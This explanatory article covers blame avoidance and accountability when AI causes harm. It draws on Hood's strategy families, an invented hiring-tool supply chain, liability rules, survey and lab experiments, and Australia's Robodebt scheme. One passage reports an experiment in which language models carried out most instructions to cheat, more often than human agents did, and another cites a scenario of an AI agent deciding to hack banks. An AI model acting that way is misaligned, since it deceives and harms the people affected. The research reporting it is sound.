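# How blame is avoided when AI causes harm, and which liability and audit rules resist it

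## How blame is avoided, and what accountability for AI requires

Blame avoidance is what people or organisations do, before or after a failure, to escape blame or its consequences. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in ministries, welfare agencies and the offices of heads of government. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence because a single AI product usually involves several organisations. One company trains a model, another builds software on it, and a third uses that software on the public. When the product harms someone, each company can blame the others, and each may have good reason to.

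The study of blame avoidance dates from *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, an article by the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986). Weaver argued that politicians want to escape blame for unpopular acts more than they want credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He called this negativity bias. A minister who raises a benefit by £10 a week and later cuts it by £10 ends up less popular than before, because recipients resent the cut more than they appreciated the increase. Officials therefore have reason to prefer the decision that is easiest to defend, which may not be the best one.

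Companies have no voters, but Kuipers and Brändström's *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises* extends the argument to executives of organisations in general, whose careers and reputations are also at stake after a disaster. An AI company might fear a damages award, losing a customer or a new regulation. The extension is reasonable, though most of the evidence still concerns elected politicians facing newspaper coverage.

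### Three families of strategy

In 2010 the Oxford political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*, sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three families.

Presentational strategies shape how people see the event, through denial, excuse, justification, timing or choice of words. For example, a rail company might cancel forty trains because it lacks drivers and announce "operational disruption". Agency strategies change who formally decides. If a hospital contracts out its cleaning and an infection spreads through a ward, the managers can blame the contractor. Massey, reviewing Hood's book, writes that such arrangements give senior people "a veneer of deniability" even where their own decisions on budgets and training helped to cause the accident. In a policy strategy, the official relies on procedure by following a protocol, doing what everyone else does, or leaving the choice to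 the user. A doctor uses this strategy when she orders a scan she thinks is pointless because the guideline lists it.

Governments used formulas to avoid blame long before they used machine learning. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver 2013) describes "government by autopilot", in which legislators set a trigger, such as a deficit in the pension fund, and a formula later cuts benefits or raises contributions without a further vote. Politicians can still override the formula, and in Sweden and Germany they softened automatic pension cuts as elections approached. A formula presumably protects the politicians who adopted it only while the public believes they could not have overridden it. Experiments can test whether an algorithm protects them any better.

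Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) point out in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* that agency and policy strategies can deflect blame only if they are in place before a failure. Once the story has broken, officials have to rely largely on presentation. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, describe two kinds of early move. One kind reduces the chance that anyone will object, such as choosing a policy whose benefits come at once and whose costs come late and are spread thinly. The other prepares a defence that may never be needed. Officials who grant early parole to dangerous prisoners, for example, often rely on expert commissions, which gives them an expert opinion to cite if a released prisoner reoffends. Both kinds of move require information about where the danger lies and the formal authority to shift responsibility elsewhere. A junior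 official, or a small software firm that buys from a very large one, may have the information but not the authority.

The most important arrangements for avoiding blame when AI causes harm may be in place years before anyone is hurt. They are found in contracts, terms of use and organisation charts.

### The staged retreat

Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, define blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility, so people facing blame after a failure can dispute either one. Disputing the harm is the stronger defence, because if nothing bad happened, there is nobody to blame. This leads to the idea of a "staged retreat", in which officials first deny that there is a problem. If that fails, they admit the problem but deny responsibility, and they accept both only if that fails too. The book chapter *Confront or concede?* describes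 a different last stage, in which politicians who can no longer deny the severity of the event or their responsibility for it deny that they deserve punishment. A company can similarly admit the mistake but contest what it has to pay.

Hood, Jennings and their co-workers tested the sequence on two British exam failures. In 2000 the Scottish exam authority sent out results that were missing or wrong for some 16,700 of about 147,000 candidates. In 2002 confusion over grade boundaries in England led to regrading, which raised the overall grades of 1,945 candidates. The researchers scored the blame in about a hundred days of newspaper stories and coded every response from ministers and exam bodies. Ministers took between two and three weeks from the start of the uproar to admit both the problem and responsibility for it, and they issued denials before doing so. But in both countries they announced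 inquiries before they denied anything, and new accusations prompted a second round of defence. The English exam regulator never admitted responsibility.

The retreat did little to help the ministers. In Scotland none of their moves had a measurable effect on the next day's blame. In England seven of twelve did, but two of those, both instant rebuttals, increased it. Four of the five that reduced blame included an apology or a practical remedy. Delegation did not help the ministers much either. The head of the Scottish authority resigned on the third day, which left ministers with nobody to dismiss for the next twelve weeks. The English education minister dismissed the head of the regulator, who promptly criticized her in public. The minister resigned on day 71 over what had turned out to be the smaller of the two errors.

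Other evidence supports this. Hood, Jennings and Copeland compared how four heads of government, including Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, responded to personal scandals. Taken together, the responses did not lower blame the next day, though statements the leaders made in person did. Kuipers and Brändström conclude from a wider reading of the literature that denial is the most common strategy and the least effective. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

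This evidence doesn't settle what a company should expect. Blame in the press is only one of the risks it faces, and accepting blame in public may give claimants evidence to use against it, so a lawyer can still be right to advise a denial that fails with the press. Responses to blame also depend on political institutions. *Confront or concede?* drew on interviews with senior figures and found that the staged retreat dominated in New South Wales, where one party usually governs, but not in the Netherlands, where parties usually share power.

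### Accountability, and how it hollows out

Bad press is a weak form of accountability. *Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2005) defines accountability as a social relationship in which an actor feels an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to some significant other, called the forum. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor first informs the forum about what it did, the forum then questions the actor, and finally the forum passes judgement, often with a sanction. Bovens was writing about public managers. For companies, a felt obligation is too weak a requirement. The actor must have to answer whether it wants to or not, and the forum must be able to impose consequences.

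An accountability regime is hollowed out when its rules remain in force but almost nobody has to answer under them, and failure at any one stage is enough to cause this. There may be no identifiable actor for the forum to summon, or no usable evidence with which to question one. Even with plenty of evidence, there may be no forum with power. The exam board at the centre of the English failure was not formally a public body, so the education minister had no legal means of dismissing its head, who stayed in post and never accepted personal responsibility. Finally, the forum may do its work, but consequences may come too late or not at all. Court proceedings over the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster were still running thirty years later, and by then, Kuipers and Brändström note, many of the witnesses and victims' relatives had died.

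### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Bovens adds that people change jobs, so a committee member who proposed a rule may have moved to another department by the time it fails. One answer is to hold the organisation to account instead of looking for the guilty individual. This leaves the forum with much less to investigate, but the penalty may come late, fall on innocent staff, or be paid from public funds.

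*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, lists four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is many hands, meaning that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The second is bugs, which programmers regard as inevitable, so nobody answers for them. The third is the habit of blaming the computer, as when a clerk says "the system" made a mistake. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a software company claims full property rights in its program but uses the licence to disclaim responsibility for what the program does. Machine learning strengthens the excuse that bugs are inevitable, because developers do not write explicit instructions for each task and so know less about how the systems will behave in use.

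Two later ideas describe where blame goes when it doesn't reach the people in control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer and former Bank of England economist Dan Davies describes the "accountability sink", in which a rule or system makes a decision and the person affected can't find anyone able to change it. For example, the airline employee at the gate didn't cancel your seat and can't restore it or pass your complaint to whoever wrote the policy. Unlike a crumple zone, a sink leaves nobody to take the blame, but in both cases the people who designed the arrangement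 hear little about the harm.

Much blame-shifting relies on the ambiguity of the word "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the harm. Role responsibility means having a task or duty that covers it, legal liability means being open to legal sanction, and moral responsibility means being properly subject to moral judgement. People switch between these senses, as when a supplier says "we are not responsible" and means that its contract gave it no duty, though its product plainly contributed to the harm.

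Porter and colleagues use a test for causation from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Several parties, including an AI system, can pass this test at once, and none of them needs to be the main cause. But no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages. A claim that an AI agent leaves nobody to hold accountable therefore has to be about the humans and companies around the agent.

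The same authors also ask whether anybody could perform a given role. They write that it is unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. Assigning someone such a role reliably creates a moral crumple zone.

### A hiring tool and the firms behind it

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that contribute to a deployed AI system. The most important are the developer, which trains the model, the integrator, which builds a product on someone else's model, and the deployer, which uses the system on its own behalf. Other organisations supply data, cloud computing and testing.

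In an invented but ordinary example, a supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks job applicants. A small software firm makes the tool, which sends each application, with instructions and a scoring scale, to a large language model trained by a third company. The supermarket interviews the top fifth of the list. A woman of 55 with a six-year gap in her work history applies for forty jobs there and never gets an interview.

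| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the model company) | How it trained and tested the model; little about these jobs or applicants | The model, its updates and the terms of use |
| Integrator (the software firm) | Its own instructions, scoring scale and tests; little about the training data | The design of the tool, its default settings and the sales claims |
| Deployer (the supermarket) | The jobs, the applicants and whom it hired; not why the tool ranked them as it did | Whether to buy the tool, where to set the cut-off, whether a person reviews rejections |
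| Recruiter at the supermarket | The ranked list | An override, in theory, if there is time to use it |
| Applicant | That she got no interview | Almost nothing |

Suppose the tool marks people down for gaps in employment. This may come from the model's training, from a line in the integrator's instructions about "steady work history", or from a cut-off so high that a small penalty becomes a rejection, and it may well come from all three. The developer can say that its terms of use forbid customers to rely on the model alone in hiring. The integrator can say that its tool only ranks applicants and the customer decides. The supermarket can say that it bought a tested product of the kind its competitors use. All three statements can be true. The first two are agency strategies, and the third is a policy strategy.

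The applicant would need evidence to overcome them, and the AI supply chain produces little. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain part of the difficulty in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. A model can turn many different inputs into the same output, so nobody can reliably trace a low score to its source. One system's output often becomes another system's input or training data, which makes the source even harder to find. Firms also seldom document what they depend on upstream or who depends on them downstream. A carmaker can usually trace a bad brake to a batch and recall the batch, but AI supply chains lack the separable parts that make this possible. Hopkins and colleagues argue from stylised markets rather than incident counts, so they show how responsibility could disperse but not how often it does. They also insist, rightly, that people built these chains and could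 build them differently. The supermarket, for example, could refuse to buy without access to test records. Large customers have some such leverage over their suppliers, but the applicant has none.

### Liability and audit

Negligence is the ordinary basis for suing someone whose carelessness caused harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person carrying out the same function, and so caused her loss. In a supply chain, every firm can argue that the relevant care was another firm's job, and the defendants hold the records that might prove otherwise. Policy strategies also help firms defend against negligence claims, because following industry practice helps a firm look reasonable.

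Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. She must still prove that the defendant's product or activity harmed her and, for products, usually that the product was defective. But the defendant cannot avoid liability just by showing that it followed careful procedures. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software largely for this reason.

Joint and several liability directly addresses the problem of many hands. If the developer, the integrator and the supermarket are all liable for a loss of £90,000, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that firm may then seek contributions from the others. The companies, rather than the victim, have to divide up the blame and bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt. Whether the rule also makes all three more careful depends on how the loss is divided among them.

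An audit is an examination of an organisation or system against a standard, by someone other than those who run it. Bovens counts auditors among the forums to which public managers answer, and cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called their spread the "audit explosion". An audit can supply evidence that a court or regulator lacks, but only if the standard covers the harm in question, the auditor can see the system, and the auditor is free to report bad news. An audit that fails on these points leaves the applicant worse off than no audit, because the supermarket can show her a certificate. Whether an audit serves accountability or serves as a policy strategy for avoiding blame depends on details that a statute often leaves open.

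Hood holds that some forms of blame avoidance do good, and that blaming itself can "help to pin down responsibility". Massey points out that people who fear blame are slower to bend rules on safety and corruption. In the hiring tool example, an integrator that fears being blamed for someone else's model will demand the developer's test results in writing and keep them. It does this only to protect itself, but it also creates a record that the applicant's lawyer will want.

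Nearly everybody tries to avoid blame, so an attempt to do so proves little about a case. The questions for each case are who shifted the blame, to whom, and by which strategy, and what stopped the shift or failed to stop it.

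## Experiments on whether delegating to an algorithm reduces blame

Much of the concern about AI and blame rests on the assumption that people blame a decision-maker less when an algorithm made or recommended the decision. If they don't, officials and companies gain little in public opinion by blaming the software. Researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly over the past decade, with conflicting results.

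Companies do try to shift blame to algorithms. Fares on German domestic flights rose sharply in 2017 after Lufthansa's biggest competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, as Feier, Gogoll and Uhl recount in the first version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021). Passengers stayed angry, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". But this case alone doesn't show whether passengers would have been angrier at a manager who set the fares by hand. Researchers can test for such a difference by describing the same harm to randomly assigned groups and changing only who or what caused it.

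### Public bodies in the Netherlands and China

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Respondents judged a public organisation that had discriminated against citizens through either an algorithm or a human decision. They held the organisation no less responsible when the discrimination came from an algorithm.

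Respondents did assign more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm in-house than to one that had got it from outside. This gives a city that wants to protect its reputation a reason to buy an algorithm, even though an organisation that builds its own probably understands it better and can correct it sooner.

In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) gave 1,098 Chinese citizens descriptions of administrative errors. Respondents blamed the government less when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. They blamed it more when they were given information about how deserving the victims were.

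In both studies, people rated an invented case, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. The ratings don't show whether someone would complain, change their vote or sue. The studies also concern different harms, a mistaken payment and discrimination, which people may judge differently.

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Gray and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies in which people were less outraged by sexist, ageist or racist hiring decisions when an algorithm made them, because they didn't think a machine was prejudiced. This is compatible with the Dutch result, because outrage depends heavily on motive, whereas an organisation can have a duty to treat people fairly whatever anyone's motive was. Someone can be less angry about a discriminatory algorithm and still think the organisation must answer for it.

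### Outsourcing without any AI

The Dutch finding about bought systems may be due to outsourcing rather than to the technology. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) tests whether contracting out public services protects politicians from blame. It repeats an earlier English experiment in its original Western setting and extends it to Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 participants in all. People blamed politicians less for a failed service when a private contractor ran it. The effect was typically weaker in East Asia, and the original English study had not found it.

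Outsourcing can reduce blame even when no algorithm is involved, though not everywhere. AI may matter mainly because it gives public bodies a reason to outsource. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) point out in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that private firms develop most of the algorithms American agencies use, because few agencies can afford to hire the engineers.

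### Judges who follow or reject a score

Ozer and his co-authors were testing a different idea, proposed by legal scholars, that a cautious judge would always follow a risk-scoring program. If a judge releases a defendant whom the program rated as dangerous, and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score that the judge ignored. A judge who always follows the program can cite the score if anything goes wrong, and Hood's term for this kind of blame avoidance is a policy strategy.

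In the experiment, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected the advice of an algorithm, a probation officer, or both. The researchers asked how much blame the judge deserved and pooled the answers from two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people.

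Contrary to the legal scholars' view, respondents blamed the judge more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Rejecting the algorithm raised blame by about six points. These effects are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across all the kinds of advice, and they made no difference to whether respondents would vote for the judge. The effect of the algorithm's advice did not differ significantly from that of the probation officer's. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

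Ozer and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 new respondents in 2022. The differences pointed the same way but were smaller and no longer statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the algorithm made no difference. The second study suggests that following the algorithm doesn't reduce the judge's blame because some people think the judge has given up a duty to decide. One respondent said of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that this view accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, though they warn that the estimate isn't very robust. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted them least.

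In the scenario, the judge always errs by releasing someone, and the result is a death that everyone can see. This limit matters for policy because the experiment did not measure blame for jailing a harmless person on an algorithm's advice, an error that the public will probably never learn about.

The judge also always has the final say, whereas Liu and Li (2026) varied the human's role in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*. They gave each of 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three accounts of a flawed legal recommendation. In the first, AI only searches and organises documents. In the second, it drafts a recommendation that a human reviewer can revise. In the third, it does most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checks for obvious procedural errors. On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 in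 the first account to 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third, while their rating of the AI system's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

This is a much larger effect than any in the American experiments, but Liu and Li changed the AI's role and the reviewer's powers together, so participants may have excused the reviewer for having little power. They still gave the reviewer a score of 3.87, near the middle of the scale, although the job was mostly to confirm what the machine had produced. This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, as does the finding in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) that people hold a person more responsible for a team's harmful mistake when the teammate is an AI than when it is another human.

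### Punishment with real money

Feier and colleagues (2022) let participants change each other's pay instead of surveying them about an invented official. They recruited 149 people at a German university, average age 23, to solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether a third person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on those of a delegate. For 76 participants the delegate was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make errors at the same rate. The people whose bonuses were at stake could then raise or lower the pay of whoever had made that choice by up to €4.

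When the bonus was lost, participants were slightly more generous to someone who had delegated to the algorithm than to someone who had failed personally. The average adjustments were plus €1.30 and plus €0.85, a difference of about 44 cents (p = 0.041). The difference for delegating to a human was 10 cents and not statistically significant. Because the average adjustments were positive, "punishment" in this study means a smaller reward on average.

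The study concludes that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but its figures support this only weakly. Delegating to a machine rather than a person had an advantage of about 35 cents, and the reported results include no direct test of that difference. A significant result for one kind of delegate and an insignificant result for the other do not establish that the two differ. An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the study's authors, pointed the other way, with observers rewarding people less for delegating to a machine than to a human.

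*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) had a larger sample of 633 people, who could spend points to punish selfish decision-makers. Participants considered a selfish person who had followed human advice less responsible than one who had followed AI advice, but did not punish that person any less. About a quarter of participants spent nothing on punishment. People's stated views on responsibility therefore seem to be a poor guide to how they will punish, which is a reason for caution about every survey described above.

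### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who might be blamed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Public organisation | Algorithmic and human discrimination | No reduction; more responsibility if built in-house |
| Tao and colleagues | Government | AI and human errors | Less blame with AI |
| Ozer and colleagues | Judge with the final say | Judge with and without advice | Slightly more blame, then no clear difference |
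| Liu and Li | Human reviewer | Larger and smaller roles for AI | Less responsibility as the reviewer's role shrank |
| Feier and colleagues | Person who delegated | Delegating and doing the task oneself | Slightly milder treatment with a machine |

Nationality alone doesn't explain much of the gap between the Dutch and Chinese results. If East Asian respondents were readier to excuse their governments, contracting out should have reduced blame especially well in Hong Kong and South Korea, but it worked less well there. Recent history may matter more. Dutch respondents had lived through a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over it in 2021. People who remember that may not accept software as an excuse. This explanation remains a guess because no one has run the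 same scenario in both countries.

The two experiments with real punishment disagree, so real stakes don't settle the matter either. The amount of authority the human keeps looks more important. Observers did not reduce blame for a judge who could have ignored the algorithm, but they greatly reduced it for a reviewer who could barely intervene. The evidence therefore gives officials who keep the final decision little reason to expect protection from an algorithm. An outside supplier offers better protection. The Dutch experiment and the contracting replication both support this, one with AI and one without, although the strength of the effect varies by place. It is the most reliable of the effects on public blame, and it comes from an agency strategy much older than AI.

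### Why people delegate

An excuse can do damage even if the public rejects it, because decision-makers act on the blame they expect. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2024), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this on 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each had to forecast a company's sales and received a deliberately bad forecast from an adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI system. Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10% had to justify it in writing, but the researchers told some of them that they would be excused from this if they used the adviser's forecast unchanged.

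The excuse made managers more willing to accept a bad forecast from a human adviser. Those who could use it changed the forecast by 2.8% on average, compared with 5.1% for those who could not. It had no such effect with an AI adviser, where managers changed the forecast by 6.0% with the excuse and 5.2% without it. If managers had only wanted to avoid some writing, they should have accepted the AI's forecast as readily as a human's. The researchers think managers doubted that their superiors would accept an AI as the culprit. Managers who felt more at ease dealing with the AI relied on it more. The groups were small, one with only 23 people, and the difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

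Evidence about real officials is scarcer. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which Ozer and colleagues summarise, found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect the recommendation to absorb part of the blame for a bad outcome. This explanation is an inference, because court records show what judges decided but not why. If Albright is right, judges are counting on a protection from blame that the American public doesn't seem to give them. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI*, designed an experiment to test directly whether German and Swiss municipal officials use AI to avoid blame. They were still collecting data when they presented the design in April 2026.

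People also delegate to escape their own sense of responsibility, and a machine may serve this purpose better than a person. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 people to choose between two charitable donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven. In the larger of their two studies, with German and American samples, 27.8% of those who could hand the choice to an AI did so, compared with 18.3% of those who could hand it to another person. Making the donation real rather than hypothetical increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to the human. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI.

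In the smaller study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect self-deception, because people rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when they faced a real choice and had an AI to delegate to (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Self-deception would explain why these participants favoured the AI while the managers did not, since donors deciding alone only have to convince themselves, whereas managers need to blame someone their boss will accept as the culprit.

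*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that delegation changes behaviour, from 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Honesty fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

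Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which makes the last figure look worse. But the main results held when the researchers measured how far the reported rolls exceeded the true ones. People who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the method to the machine without ever telling it to lie, much as a sales director can set an impossible target without asking anyone to mislead customers.

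Vague instructions had a larger effect than the choice of a machine over a human. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both kinds of agent, they showed no clear tendency to ask the machine for more cheating. A similar experiment on tax evasion found a small difference, with people intending machines to declare 82.9% of income and humans 85.0%. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. Still, the comparison shows that an organisation that replaces staff with software can lose subordinates who might refuse dishonest instructions.

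Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty, and nobody in their experiments faced public blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines how observers assign blame. In one scenario, one party tells another to make money, and the second independently decides to hack banks. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether it was a human or an AI. Someone who gives an AI agent a vague goal may therefore find it easier to behave badly and also attract less of the blame. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An investigator who obtains the logs can see what the person asked for.

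Responsibility can also weaken before anyone uses a system, when many people contribute to its training data (an instance of the "problem of many hands"). Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) had participants make choices that trained an algorithm, and varied how much each person's choices counted. People chose more selfishly when their own choices counted less, and the algorithm then favoured selfish decisions.

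### Public blame and legal liability

None of these experiments shows who would have to pay for a harm. Survey respondents can blame the judge or the algorithm more without blaming the other less. When a court divides a loss by fault, the shares must add up to 100%, and an AI system cannot pay any of them.

Psychology can still affect the verdict when ordinary people decide who is at fault. In the later version of their hiring research, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to consider a company legally liable for discrimination if it had used an algorithm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the researchers remove the option of assigning some to the AI.

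How much a victim recovers can depend heavily on who takes on the AI's share of the fault. Suppose jurors want to assign 40% of the fault to an AI system, 25% to the company that used it and 35% to the victim, who ignored a warning. If the company has to take on the AI's share, it pays 65% of the loss. If jurors instead scale up the other two shares in proportion, the company has about 42% of the fault and the victim about 58%. In most American states, a claimant with more than half of the fault recovers nothing, so the victim would lose the whole claim even though the jurors thought she was only 35% at fault.

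## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme, run from 2015 to 2019, in which the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand welfare payments back from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The software did arithmetic that anyone could have repeated on paper, using tax records and no machine learning.

The case is still relevant to AI because complexity can't explain what went wrong. Officials had received written legal warnings before the scheme began, and critics had identified its main fault by the end of 2016, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. Its defenders relied on delegation, procedure and selective disclosure, which would work at least as well for a system whose errors are harder to explain.

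Most of the facts come from two inquiries. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported in March 2026 on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

### Income averaging

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every fortnight, and the law ties each payment to the recipient's income in that fortnight. Robodebt used tax records that gave income for a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had hidden earnings.

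Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each, for a total of A$26,000. In the other 13 she has no work, claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and reports everything correctly. Dividing her annual income by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income each time she claimed, and the department may demand repayment of up to A$6,500 that she was entitled to.

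Uneven incomes like hers are normal among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income while Robodebt was in force, according to ANU Reporter.

Australian welfare agencies began using income averaging more than thirty years ago, according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but before Robodebt they used it only as a last resort. Experienced staff first asked employers and recipients for the fortnightly income figures, which took time. In late 2014 the department could review about 30,000 of its riskiest cases a year, while tax data for 2013–14 alone had flagged 260,000 people. Robodebt continued to use averaging but without most of the investigation that used to precede it. Its planners hoped to work through 866,857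 old cases and save about A$1 billion.

Recipients then had to do the investigating. The department invited them to show that the average was wrong, and demanded the money if they failed to. Debts went back as far as 2010–11, so people might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier, even though the department had the legal power to get the figures from the employer. Under a design paper from March 2014, recipients could phone the department or do nothing, in which case the department would apply the tax data.

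This was a policy strategy in Hood's sense, because the department could say that it had given everyone a chance to correct the figures. Its planners seem to have sincerely believed that this was enough. One told the Royal Commission that, after many conversations with the department's lawyers, the consensus was that internal reviews and appeals addressed the risk of inaccurate debts. But appeals only help people who understand the letter, still have their records and are willing to argue with the agency they depend on for income.

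### Warnings before the launch

Human Services planned the scheme with Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy. Officials from the two departments met in October 2014 to discuss it. Two of the Social Services officials later told the NACC that they had found the idea laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. Neither said so to Human Services, which probably took their silence for approval.

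On 7 November a policy official at Social Services advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation". He added that the department could not let a debt calculated this way reach a tribunal. Six weeks later one of the department's lawyers wrote that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody at Social Services passed this advice on to Human Services before Christmas.

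A lawyer at Human Services worried about the accuracy of the debts, and the department's legal division suggested telling people about a "possible debt" without naming a sum. The manager developing the scheme objected that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". A checklist attached to the draft proposal in December 2014 had a "yes" beside the question of whether anyone had assessed the legal risk, and a "no" beside whether the scheme required legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the checklist.

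By February 2015 the problem had reached Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission found that his brief described averaging and stated that it would require a change in the law. He approved further work on the proposal. A Cabinet committee agreed to the scheme on 25 March, but the document it was given mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle.

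The NACC attributed part of this omission to Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services. He had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, though he knew averaging would be central to it. The NACC did not find that he meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

The two departments and the minister could now each blame someone else. Social Services could say it had objected until Human Services changed the plan. Human Services could say Social Services had dropped its objection, and the minister could say he had relied on both. The division of work between the departments therefore served as an agency strategy, whether or not anyone intended it to.

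### How officials kept the scheme going

By the end of 2016, the scheme faced public criticism for inaccurate debts, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. That December, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, warned on television that the government would track down people with welfare debts and that they might end up in prison. This presentational strategy shifted attention from the department's calculations to the honesty of the people receiving its letters. According to an official summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, later observed that welfare fraud was minuscule but that ministers had given a very different impression.

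In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. When the Ombudsman's office asked again, the department sent that advice along with newer, more favourable advice. The Royal Commission found that the newer advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. The department also falsely told the Ombudsman's office that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. The NACC concluded that Wilson knew this was misleading.

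In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January to fix practical problems, restarted it. The investigation could have ended the scheme, but it gave officials an independent report to cite when defending it.

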